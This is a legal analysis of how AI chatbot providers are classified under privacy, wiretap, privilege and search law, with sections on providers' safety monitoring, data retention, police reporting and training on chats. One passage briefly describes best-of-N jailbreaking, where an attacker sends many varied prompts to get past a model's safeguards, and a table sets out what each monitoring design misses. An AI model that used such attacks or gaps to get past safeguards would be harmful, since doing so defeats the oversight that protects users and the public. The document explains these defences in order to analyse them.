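"Third party" has a different meaning in almost every law that uses it. A California judge may treat a vendor as an eavesdropper even though privacy statutes can treat it as an ordinary supplier. A vendor that avoids liability under CIPA because it counts as a tool of the business using it can still be an outsider when a court decides whether a conversation was confidential. Data protection law classifies companies mainly by who decides how the conversation is used, while judges in privilege and search cases look at what the speaker gave up by using the company's service.

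### Controllers and processors in Europe

If the shoe shop starts selling to customers in France, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, will cover any of their chats that contain information about an identifiable person, such as a name or an order number.

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, a controller determines "the purposes and means" of processing personal data, alone or jointly with others, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A third party is anyone other than the person the data describes, the controller, the processor, and the people who work under the direct authority of either. The shop is a controller because it decided to have an assistant answer questions about returns. A provider that only answers those questions for the shop is a processor, and therefore not a third party.

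A processor must follow the controller's documented instructions. Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks this rule by determining purposes and means itself becomes a controller "in respect of that processing." If the provider secretly trained on the shop's chats, it would be the controller for the training but still the processor for the answers. It would then need its own lawful basis for the training and would have to tell the customers what it was doing. CIPA does not divide a vendor's role by purpose, so a vendor that reads a message in transit for two purposes at once is still either a third party or a tool.

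The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, finalized guidelines on the roles of controller and processor in 2021. Under these guidelines, a company's role depends on what it actually does, so a contract that calls the provider a processor doesn't by itself make it one. A processor may choose the technical details, such as which servers to use. The controller must decide the essentials, including which data the processor handles, how long it keeps them and who may see them.

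The shop's provider probably wrote the 30-day storage period into its standard terms. That doesn't necessarily make the provider a controller, because the Board accepts that a supplier may draft the contract as long as the customer makes the final decision to approve it. But the Board doesn't excuse a small customer that accepts unlawful terms from a powerful supplier.

Technical ability matters much less here than it does under the capability test. In one of the Board's examples, cleaners might see papers on the desks in an office, but their contract forbids them to look at personal data. They are third parties, and the company that hired them must keep the papers secure. A company can also be a controller without ever having access to the data. A European regulator would therefore care less than Judge Lin did about whether a provider could technically use its records for something else,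 though that ability would still matter when the regulator assessed security.

The staff's checks for misuse are harder to classify. If the shop asked for them, the provider is probably still the shop's processor. If the provider checks every deployer's chats under its own policy, and would continue even if the shop objected, it is probably the controller for those checks.

A deployer can also share responsibility with the company whose software it installs. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice considered an online clothing retailer whose website included Facebook's "Like" button, which sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. The court held that the retailer and Facebook could be joint controllers of the collection and transmission, but that the retailer was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. This shared responsibility resembles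 liability under the aiding clause in section 631, except that the retailer is responsible for its own part in the processing, not for helping Facebook break the law.

A company that runs its own chatbot has little room to dispute that it is a controller under the GDPR. In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority treated Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, as the controller and fined it €5 million. The authority found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for its processing and had given users an inadequate privacy notice. It also found that Luka had no age checks when the authority first intervened in 2023, although Luka said that minors could not use the service. Luka could argue under CIPA that its users were talking to Luka itself, and this would be a strong defense, but the same fact helps to make it responsible for the data under the GDPR.

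### California's service providers

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which voters expanded in 2020, borrows some of this structure but relies more on contracts. It applies to businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million and to some smaller ones that deal heavily in personal information. A shop with 10,000 assistant users a year may be too small, but we will assume the Act covers this one.

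A service provider processes personal information on the business's behalf under a written contract. The contract must forbid the service provider to sell the information or use it for purposes the contract doesn't specify or outside their direct relationship. With some exceptions, it must also forbid combining the information with data from elsewhere. A contractor is someone, such as a consultant, to whom the business makes the information available under similar restrictions, which the contractor must certify that it understands. A third party is anyone other than a service provider, a contractor or the business with which the consumer intentionally interacts.

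A vendor without the required contract is therefore not a service provider, even if it handles personal information carefully. In March 2025, the state's privacy agency fined American Honda Motor $632,500, partly because Honda had shared personal information with advertising technology companies without producing contracts with the necessary terms.

The agency's regulations also let a service provider use personal information internally to build or improve the services it provides to the business, even if the contract doesn't list that purpose. The provider may not use the information to perform services for someone else. In the agency's example, an email marketing company may improve its service by studying how one client's customers respond to messages, and offer the improved service to all its clients. It may not use that client's mailing list to send another client's messages.

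By analogy, a provider might study a shop's chats to make its assistant better at answering questions about returns, then offer the improved assistant to other shops. It is less clear that the rule covers training a general-purpose model, because much of what the model learns would have little to do with the service the shop bought. The shoe shop's provider couldn't rely on the rule without breaking its contract, which forbids training.

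A company can be a lawful service provider under the consumer privacy regulations and still be accused of eavesdropping under CIPA. Drift was a possible third party under CIPA because it allegedly used Peloton's chats to improve its own software, but the privacy regulations might allow much the same use.

Section 1798.175 of the Civil Code, part of the consumer privacy act, provides that if the act conflicts with another law, the one that gives consumers' privacy the greatest protection controls. This weakens a vendor's argument that the act should prevail because it is newer and more detailed. The two laws may not conflict at all, since a vendor can obey both by getting everyone's consent before it reads the messages. The customer would also have little reason to sue under the consumer privacy act, which allows private suits only over certain data breaches.

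### Typing a legal problem into a chatbot

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential conversations with a lawyer out of court. A client who repeats the conversation to an outsider usually loses the privilege. In 2026, judges had to decide whether a chatbot's provider counts as an outsider.

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read documents recording a defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Bradley Heppner, a company executive, knew he was the target of a fraud investigation when he asked Claude to help him work out his defense. His lawyers had not told him to do this, though he later gave them the results. FBI agents seized about thirty-one of these documents when they arrested him in November 2025.

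Judge Rakoff thought the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough to defeat the privilege. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, trained on them, and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Finally, he held that Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice, although he considered this a closer question. If Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might have been treated like an expert who assists a lawyer and comes within the privilege.

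Heppner's lawyers also suggested that some of the information he typed had come from them. Judge Rakoff answered in a footnote that Heppner had given up any privilege in that information, "just as if he had shared it with any other third party."

The main ruling is hard to fault, because Heppner sought help from something that was not his lawyer. The footnote goes further. Saving a lawyer's letter in an online document also gives it to an outside company, but courts do not ordinarily treat that alone as giving up the privilege. *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) calls the decision flawed and asks what would happen to a defendant who used an AI translator. It would be strange if a software interpreter destroyed the privilege when a human interpreter who helps a client talk to a lawyer does not.

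The title of the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* suggests the best answer to that criticism. A chatbot replies to a client's words, whereas an online document only stores them. A translator falls between the two because it produces new words but adds no opinion. In the wiretap cases, Ulrich's tape recorder differs from an AI provider in the same way.

A business subscription that bars the provider from training on chats or disclosing them would weaken Judge Rakoff's finding on confidentiality, but the model would still not be a lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) therefore warns that his reasoning applies to some enterprise services that let nonlawyers ask legal questions. It suggests that companies set up legal chatbots as agents of their lawyers and have lawyers supervise how the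 chatbots are used.

### Work prepared for a lawsuit

Heppner also claimed work product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation. Judge Rakoff rejected the claim because Heppner had written the documents on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. Rakoff disagreed with an earlier New York ruling, *Shih v. Petal Card*, that had protected a litigant's own preparations without requiring a lawyer to direct them.

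He announced his decision from the bench on February 10, 2026. On the same day, Judge Patti, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* explains that the plaintiff was representing herself and the judge refused to make her hand over material showing how she had used AI tools in the case. According to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*, he reasoned that telling an outsider generally waives attorney-client privilege but is not enough to waive work product protection. He did not think it mattered that an AI tool "may have administrators somewhere in the background."

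That distinction makes sense because work product protection mainly keeps a litigant's preparations from the other side. A litigant who tells OpenAI's employees something has told outsiders, but not her opponent. The two rulings also conflict less than they appear to, because Warner had no lawyer and had to prepare her own case, whereas Heppner had lawyers and acted without them.

Two state courts agreed with Warner in June. In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, a Texas Business Court judge privately reviewed ChatGPT conversations that the plaintiff had withheld. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that he rejected the argument that a nonlawyer who shares information with ChatGPT necessarily waives work product protection. The next day, in *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York judge blocked a subpoena for a litigant's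 entire ChatGPT account. According to Jones Walker, she held that using an AI tool does not waive that protection or give up confidentiality. Her view of confidentiality more directly challenges Judge Rakoff's ruling.

A court order can impose a stricter rule. Alan Tillman, who was representing himself in a trademark dispute with Airbnb, let OpenAI's Codex agent work with a folder of Airbnb's confidential files. A protective order in the case required written assurances about deletion, access and security before anyone submitted such files to an AI tool. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that a Kansas magistrate judge held on December 2, 2026 that giving the agent access counted as submission. Tillman conceded that the program had reviewed an expert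 report, so the judge did not have to decide whether the same would be true of an agent that could open the files but never did.

None of these rulings would help the shoe shop's customer much. Suppose a boot's heel broke, she was hurt, and she typed her lawyer's advice into the shop's chat window while asking for a refund. She would have disclosed the advice to the shop, her likely opponent in court, so it would make no difference whether the provider was an outsider.

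### The third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches by the government. Police usually need a warrant to intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people have no such expectation in information they voluntarily give to someone else.

The third-party doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases about business records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court ruled that a bank customer had no protected privacy interest in the checks and deposit slips the bank held. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man dialed on his telephone. Read broadly, these cases would let police demand, without a warrant, anything a user typed to an AI provider.

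The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies had obtained records showing which cell sites a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search because the records revealed far more about his life than checks or dialed numbers could, and because he had not really chosen to share them, since a phone creates them whenever it is on and people can hardly live without one.

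On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended that ruling in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police looking for a bank robber had obtained two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements from Google's Location History. The government argued that Chatrie had shared the data voluntarily because users must turn the service on. Justice Kagan replied that nearly everything on a smartphone requires some such choice, and that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do." She also compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even though Google stores them. The Court left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

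### What courts have said about chat logs

*Chatrie* does not mention chatbots. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal decision on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chat histories. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), the lawyers Suarez and Mieczkowski argue that users do. They call a chat log the purest example of the personal record that Justice Kagan described, but warn that *Chatrie*, a case about location, cannot prove the point by itself. They combine it with *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court required a warrant for the contents of emails held by a commercial provider.

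The government's best reply is that users share prompts more deliberately than location records. Justice Kagan wrote that Chatrie had not shared his movements in the normal sense of "wanting a third party to see or use" them. A person who asks ChatGPT about an illness does want OpenAI's system to use the question. But wanting a program to answer is very different from wanting a company's staff, let alone the police, to read the question. *Warshak* supports that distinction, because the court held that an email provider's ability to open messages did not end the owner's expectation of privacy in them.

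The *Warshak* court suggested that the result might differ if a provider announced that it would audit, inspect and monitor its subscribers' emails. The shop's consent notice tells customers that the provider's staff may read some chats to check for misuse. This helps the provider against a wiretap claim, but prosecutors could use it to argue that the customers had no expectation of privacy. Occasional checks for misuse seem a poor reason to give the police access to every chat, and *Chatrie* makes the prosecutors' argument harder, since Google also used location records to improve its apps.

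Other rulings are less favorable to users. The lawyer William Fallon cites *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. Colorado's highest court had reached the opposite conclusion in 2023, under the state constitution. In *Heppner*, Judge Rakoff quoted a January 2026 order in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, under which users have no substantial privacy interests in conversations that they voluntarily disclosed to ChatGPT and that OpenAI kept in the normal course of business. That order did not concern a police search, and it predates *Chatrie*, whose reasoning is hard to reconcile with it.

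Prosecutors have been obtaining warrants for chatbot records, so judges have little occasion to decide whether warrants are required. In *United States v. Kim*, a Manhattan judge refused in June 2026 to quash a warrant for a fraud defendant's ChatGPT records, as Suarez and Mieczkowski report. The defendant had argued that the search would expose his defense strategy. The judge left him free to claim privilege over particular items later.

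Investigators have also used a prompt to find an unknown user. In a child exploitation case, a suspect told an undercover agent that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The Congressional Research Service reports that federal authorities obtained a warrant in September 2025 requiring OpenAI to identify whoever had entered that prompt. The prompt was so specific that it probably singled out one person. A demand to identify everyone who had asked about a common subject would be much more like a general warrant, which the Fourth Amendment forbids.

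### Whether a statute protects prompts

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, partly because it feared that the Constitution might not protect data held by computer companies. The act restricts what communication services and remote computing services may disclose, and sets out the legal process the government needs to obtain data from them. Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell argue from the act's legislative history that it covers prompts sent to an AI service for processing (Stanford CIS, 2026).

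Survivors, families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI over a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, and OpenAI wanted to keep the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT secret. In December a federal judge in California ordered their release (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. She allowed narrow redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons. Another provider with better evidence could still persuade a court that the act covers its service.

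An AI provider seems to fit the definition of a remote computing service well, since the definition includes offering the public computer storage or processing. But the act protects contents only if the service holds them solely to provide storage or processing and has no authority to access them for other services. A contract that allows training could therefore weaken a user's protection under this act too, even if the provider never trained on anything.

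### The shoe shop's provider under each law

The table covers the case where the shop also sells in France, its provider's contract meets California's requirements, and the provider checks chats for misuse under its own policy.

| Body of law | Likely classification of the provider | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Processor when it answers customers; probably controller when its staff check for misuse | The shop chose the purpose of the answers, and the provider chose the purpose of the checks |
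| California Consumer Privacy Act | Service provider | A written contract limits what it may do with the chats |
| Attorney-client privilege | Outsider, with no privileged conversation to overhear | The customer is writing to a shop, not to her lawyer |
| Fourth Amendment | Unsettled; probably a holder of private messages, from which police need a warrant to take them | Whether a court considers chats more like emails or bank records |
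| Stored Communications Act | Possibly a remote computing service | Whether it may access the chats for anything beyond storage and processing |

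## Monitoring conversations for safety

The shoe shop's provider keeps each chat for 30 days, and its staff read a small sample to check for misuse. Since the provider does not train on the chats, these checks are the main reason to doubt that it is only the shop's tool. Most customers would support the purpose of the checks, because people use AI models to run scams and attack computer systems.

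### From an automated flag to the police

Monitoring usually starts with software. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, hash matching, blocklists and reasoning models among the tools the company uses. A classifier scores text for signs of a violation, such as a threat. Hash matching compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images.

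If the software flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it in context and considers any pattern in the user's behavior over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke OpenAI's rules, or pass the case on for closer review. OpenAI bans users for serious violations, looks for their other accounts and lets them appeal. Investigators assess a smaller number of cases against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. In an earlier statement, OpenAI said it was not reporting self-harm cases to the police because exchanges with ChatGPT are so private.

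Other providers set different limits on who can read a conversation. By default, no Anthropic employee can read stored chats with the company's most capable models, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers can open a chat through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Google warns users of its consumer Gemini apps that human reviewers see some of their data. Some of those reviewers work for outside companies, as do the reviewers in the September suit over ChatGPT conversations.

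### How long providers keep conversations

Providers publish their retention periods. OpenAI does so for its API, Google Cloud for other companies' models that it designates "Advanced AI," and Google for its own API in *Abuse monitoring*. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for much longer than the others, both on its consumer products (*How long do you store my data?*) and, as it tells commercial customers, on its business products.

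| Service | What the company keeps | Usual period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts, responses and classifier results | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic's most capable models | Prompts and outputs | 30 days |
| Anthropic, flagged chats | Prompts and outputs | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic, flagged chats | Classifier scores | Up to 7 years |
| Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days |
| "Advanced AI" models on Google Cloud | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

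OpenAI may keep API logs longer than these periods if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Human review can also depend on the type of contract. For one specialized Gemini model, Google Cloud by default exempts customers who have a master agreement. A large retailer might therefore be able to keep Google's staff from reading its customers' chats when a small shop using the same model could not.

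### Whether the checks serve the shop or the provider

The checks can help the shop. If a thief steals its API key (the credential its software uses to reach the model), the shop may have to pay for the thief's requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Monitoring could also catch a visitor who uses the returns assistant to write scam emails at the shop's expense.

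A provider can hardly claim that it monitors conversations solely for the benefit of customers who asked it not to. OpenAI describes its abuse logs as necessary to enforce its own policies and agreements, and a deployer needs OpenAI's approval to keep its customers' words out of them. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even for customers that previously had zero data retention. It acknowledges that many of these customers, especially in regulated industries, found the models difficult to use on those terms.

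The wording of *Peloton* suggests that a mixed purpose is enough to make a provider a third party under the extension test. If so, the shop's provider probably loses. But Facebook, NaviStone and Drift had all allegedly made commercial use of what they collected. A provider that only looks for misuse learns only that the question about the boots is harmless. A court could reasonably treat such a check as part of the service the shop bought, like the virus scanning that comes with an email account.

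That argument is much weaker if the provider also uses flagged chats for another purpose. ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Safety-Flagging Carve-Out* reports that Anthropic's privacy policy lets it train on chats flagged for safety even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic is a party to conversations in its own consumer app, so that clause does not make it an eavesdropper there. But if the shop's contract had a similar clause, a plaintiff could point to a use of the customer's words that continues after the safety check. Google's Gemini API documentation limits the use of data logged for abuse monitoring to policy enforcement, which is safer wording for a deployer that hopes to rely on the extension test.

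### Why stored logs matter under the capability test

Under the capability test, the provider's reasons for keeping a log don't matter. The provider can read a safety log and could use it for something else, and after *Ambriz* a contract forbidding other uses may not keep the provider from being a third party. The shop's provider is therefore probably a third party even if it never trains a model on the chats.

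Strict access rules help only a little. An access log showing that Anthropic's reviewers opened only flagged chats would be good evidence under the extension test, but it would also confirm that reviewers can open chats. Encrypting the chats with keys that only the deployer holds is more effective, because the provider's staff then cannot read them. A plaintiff could object that the provider could rewrite its software to make copies, but a provider that keeps no logs could do the same.

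The customer would still have to show that the provider read her message in transit. Staff who open the log read the message after it has arrived, but a classifier may check it in transit. Using a classifier that distinguishes a joke about violence from a plan seems to count as the effort to understand a message that *Torres* requires, but hash matching probably doesn't.

A live classifier could create a separate problem for the provider. Even if a court excuses the model's processing of the question because the shop's software requested an answer, the customer could argue that the shop never requested a score for how dangerous she seemed.

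### The federal exception for protecting a service

The federal Wiretap Act expressly permits some monitoring. Under section 2511(2)(a)(i), employees and agents of a communication service may intercept, disclose or use messages in the normal course of their work, while doing something that is "a necessary incident" to providing the service or to protecting the provider's "rights or property." In the 1970s, phone companies relied on this exception against callers who used "blue boxes," devices that imitated the network's tones to make free calls. Courts let the companies record enough to prove the fraud but did not let them listen to calls at will.

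An AI provider that looks for stolen API keys has a similar reason to monitor, because the thief is using its computers without permission. The exception fits poorly when the provider is looking for someone who plans to hurt a stranger. The provider might be sued if it misses such a person, but calling that risk a threat to its property stretches the statute.

The monitoring must also be necessary, and reading a sample of ordinary chats is harder to justify than reading flagged ones. For public voice services, the exception allows random monitoring only for mechanical or service quality checks. That could matter for a company whose AI agent answers phones.

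This exception may not apply at all, because, like the ordinary course exception, it covers only communication services, and the shop's provider may not be one.

### Emergency disclosure to the police

Different rules apply when a provider tells the police what it found. If the Stored Communications Act covers an AI service, section 2702 generally forbids the provider to disclose the contents of users' messages. An exception permits, but does not compel, disclosure to a government agency if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Another exception covers evidence of a crime, but only if the provider obtained the message inadvertently, a condition that a provider searching for such evidence is unlikely to meet.

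OpenAI's policy on government requests largely follows the emergency exception. Officials must explain the emergency, why they have no time to obtain legal process, and how the data would help. Without an emergency, American authorities need a warrant or its equivalent to get the contents of a conversation from OpenAI's US company.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months, OpenAI received 10 emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one, while Anthropic received none. These figures cover government requests, so they do not show how often a company contacts the police on its own initiative.

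Judge Corley found in December that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. If it does not apply, OpenAI does not need the emergency exception, but its users are also not protected by the act's general ban on disclosure.

### What CIPA offers an AI provider

CIPA gives an AI provider nothing comparable. Section 631(b), which protected Google on Verizon's calls, applies to telephone companies and their agents. Section 633.5 lets a party to a confidential conversation, but not an outsider, record evidence of certain crimes, including extortion, kidnapping and violent felonies. Even a party must reasonably believe the evidence relates to such a crime, so the section would not excuse a provider that logs every chat before it suspects anyone.

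The provider's staff could therefore face the same difficulty as the lineman in *Tavernetti*, who told the police about a drug deal he had overheard. Suppose the shop's provider is a third party, its classifier reads a threat in transit, and a reviewer calls the police. The third clause of section 631(a) forbids the provider to communicate what it learned, and the federal emergency exception does not override that clause.

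The reviewer could argue that the call was necessary to save a life, and few juries would want to punish her for it. But a provider should not have to rely on a jury's sympathy in emergencies. The shop could reduce the risk by adding a sentence to its consent notice saying that the provider may report serious threats to the police.

### What monitoring has caught and missed

OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). One operation was a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister. The people behind several other accounts posed as a dating agency, law firms or US officials, and used ChatGPT alongside other tools such as social media accounts.

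A request for a post criticizing a politician looks ordinary by itself, so an investigator may need records from many accounts to recognize a coordinated campaign. This is a good reason to keep some data for a while, but not to let employees browse ordinary customers' chats.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting raises harder questions about what a provider should do after it detects a danger. In February 2026, the shooter killed eight people and wounded dozens more in the British Columbia town. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company's software had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). After a human review, OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had not identified credible and imminent planning. OpenAI discovered a second account only after the shooter's name became public.

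O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, to cover users who might pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She said OpenAI would now report the banned account. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. According to Global News, Solomon responded that OpenAI had not given a detailed plan for carrying out its commitments, and he did not rule out new legislation.

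In a later meeting, Solomon asked OpenAI to apply its new standards to cases it had already flagged, and CEO Sam Altman agreed, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California that September for allegedly failing to warn the police, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports.

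The case supports monitoring, but it does not show that OpenAI needed to read more conversations. Its software found the account about eight months before the shooting. In hindsight, the decision not to call the police looks wrong. Better records might have helped OpenAI connect the second account to the first, but they would not have changed its threshold for reporting. CIPA was not the obstacle, because the shooter was writing to OpenAI itself.

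### Laws that presuppose monitoring

An operator cannot comply with some laws unless it examines what users write. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, forbids operators to offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report the number of these referrals each year. New York requires a similar protocol for AI companions.

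SB 243 does not require anyone to read or store the conversations. Software can detect a message about suicide, show a hotline number and update a running total. The annual report must leave out users' personal information. The law excludes customer service bots, so it does not cover the shoe shop. If a small company builds a companion app on a rented model, that company is responsible for complying. A provider that runs the check for it has a better argument under the extension test, because it helps the deployer obey the law.

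Federal law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they learn about, but not to search for it. OpenAI submitted 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 15,079 for the same period. Of those, 12,614 came from hash matching, which does not require software to interpret anyone's conversation.

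### Surveillance and false alarms

The journalist Noor Al-Sibai described the angry public reaction when OpenAI disclosed that it might report threatening users to the police. The objection is reasonable even if most reports to the police are justified. People ask chatbots about illnesses and violent thoughts they have not mentioned to anyone else. Some will stop asking if they expect a stranger to read their questions, including some people the answers would have helped.

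Because serious threats are rare, even an accurate classifier will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every million conversations involve a real plan to hurt someone, and that a classifier catches 9 of them but also flags one in every thousand harmless conversations. It will flag about 1,009 conversations per million, and fewer than 1 percent of the flags will be correct. With the same error rate, the shoe shop's 20,000 conversations a year would include no real threat in most years but would produce about 20 false alarms, one of which might come from a customer who wrote that her new heels were killing her.

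A human reviewer can dismiss that flag in seconds, but only by reading the customer's chat. Leaving out human review protects privacy, but Microsoft warns its customers that it may also make abuse detection less accurate.

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how often enforcement goes wrong. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 11 percent of the appeals and 0.4 percent of the bans. Neither percentage is the true error rate, since most banned users did not appeal. The 11.4 million also includes bans unrelated to dangerous conversations, such as those for using Claude from an unsupported region.

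A mistaken report is more serious than a mistaken ban, which the user can appeal, because it can send armed police to an innocent person's home. OpenAI's more flexible criteria for reporting users should make the company less likely to miss someone like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, but they also make it more likely to report people who are writing fiction or venting their anger.

### Comparing monitoring designs

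A provider can check each exchange as it happens without storing anything. This can stop an obvious request for a scam email, but it misses patterns across requests. Anthropic gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking," in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different prompts, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards.

Zero data retention restricts storage but does not turn off these live checks. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that its real-time classifiers still apply to all traffic under this arrangement. The promise not to store anything also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them. It can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.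 Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag. A deployer's lawyer should look for such exceptions before telling a court that the provider keeps nothing.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both designed systems that look for patterns in conversations without showing their staff the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing. Conversations stay on the deployer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the deployer controls. Automated systems examine related conversations together, and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a problem unless the deployer chooses to share more.

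Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in September 2026, comes closer to monitoring by the deployer. The deployer can store the data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's software analyzes the data and alerts the deployer, whose employees decide how to respond.

This gives the provider a stronger defense under the capability test, because the readable record stays with a party to the conversation. But it relies on the deployer to investigate alerts. A large bank has security staff to do this, while a small shoe shop may leave alerts unread for weeks. A fraudulent business will not investigate itself, so the provider still needs enough information to cut it off. Private Safety Processing is not available to individual users on consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

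Aggregate analysis shows a provider's staff what large groups of users are doing rather than what any one of them wrote. Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, uses a model to summarize conversations, groups similar ones and shows analysts a description of each group. To protect people's privacy, it leaves out groups that are too small. Anthropic said Clio had found a network of accounts producing search engine spam, whose individual conversations looked harmless. Clio also found conversations that other safety systems had wrongly flagged, such as chats about combat in *Dungeons & Dragons*.

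Clio would be much less useful for finding a lone attacker, whose conversations do not belong to a large group. A provider that ran Clio on a deployer's chats would also be studying them partly for its own purposes, which would weaken its case under the extension test.

| Design | What it detects well | What it can miss | Who can read the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live checks without storage | Obvious misuse in one exchange | Patterns across requests and accounts | Only the provider's software |
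| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Patterns across related conversations | Context that a human reviewer would notice | The deployer's staff and the provider's software |
| Monitoring by the deployer | Stolen credentials and misuse by customers or staff | Alerts that the deployer ignores, and its own wrongdoing | The deployer's staff and the provider's software |
| Aggregate analysis | Widespread or coordinated misuse | A single dangerous person | The provider's software, while analysts see summaries |
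| Human review by a named provider, with notice | Threats whose meaning depends on context | Anything the software does not flag or the staff do not sample | The provider's reviewers |

The shoe shop could manage with live checks and by storing flagged chats in its own account for its own staff to read. Few conversations about returns would justify review by the provider's employees. Human review is much harder to replace for ChatGPT, because there is no deployer to do it and somebody has to judge whether a threat is serious before calling the police.

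## Training on conversations

The shoe shop's contract bars its provider from training models on the chats. Under the extension test, this promise is the provider's best evidence that it works only for the shop. The strength of that evidence depends on what "training" covers, because a provider can also learn from old conversations in ways that don't change a model.

### What a provider can do with old chats

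Repairing one customer's system is the easiest reuse to defend. Suppose the shop complains that its assistant keeps wrongly telling people they can return worn boots. The provider's engineers read twenty chats, notice that the model misreads one line of the returns policy, and rewrite the model's instructions. They have read shoppers' messages, but only to fix that shop's assistant.

If the engineers instead use those chats to adjust the model every retailer uses, the shop and its competitors all get a better assistant. Drift allegedly did something similar with Peloton's chats, and the judge did not think Drift was acting solely for Peloton. Other laws are more permissive. In *Lisota*, Judge Jenkins considered such improvement incidental to the service, and California's privacy regulations let a service provider do some of it, but neither rule is a defense under section 631.

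Training a general-purpose model is even harder to describe as work for the shop, because a chat about boots might very slightly improve a model that the provider sells to hospitals and law firms.

A contract that forbids only "training" would still let a provider use conversations to evaluate its models. To build an evaluation, a provider collects questions, decides what a good answer looks like, and scores new models against it. It could keep the question about the boots as a test item for years without ever training on it. If the provider runs the test before it updates the shop's assistant, it can say that it is checking the shop's product. But if it uses the scores to decide which model to sell next, it is using the question for its own benefit.

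A provider would most clearly be a third party, under either test, if it sold chats or shared them with companies that wanted them for their own business. Sharing chats with a subcontractor that only stores them for the provider is different.

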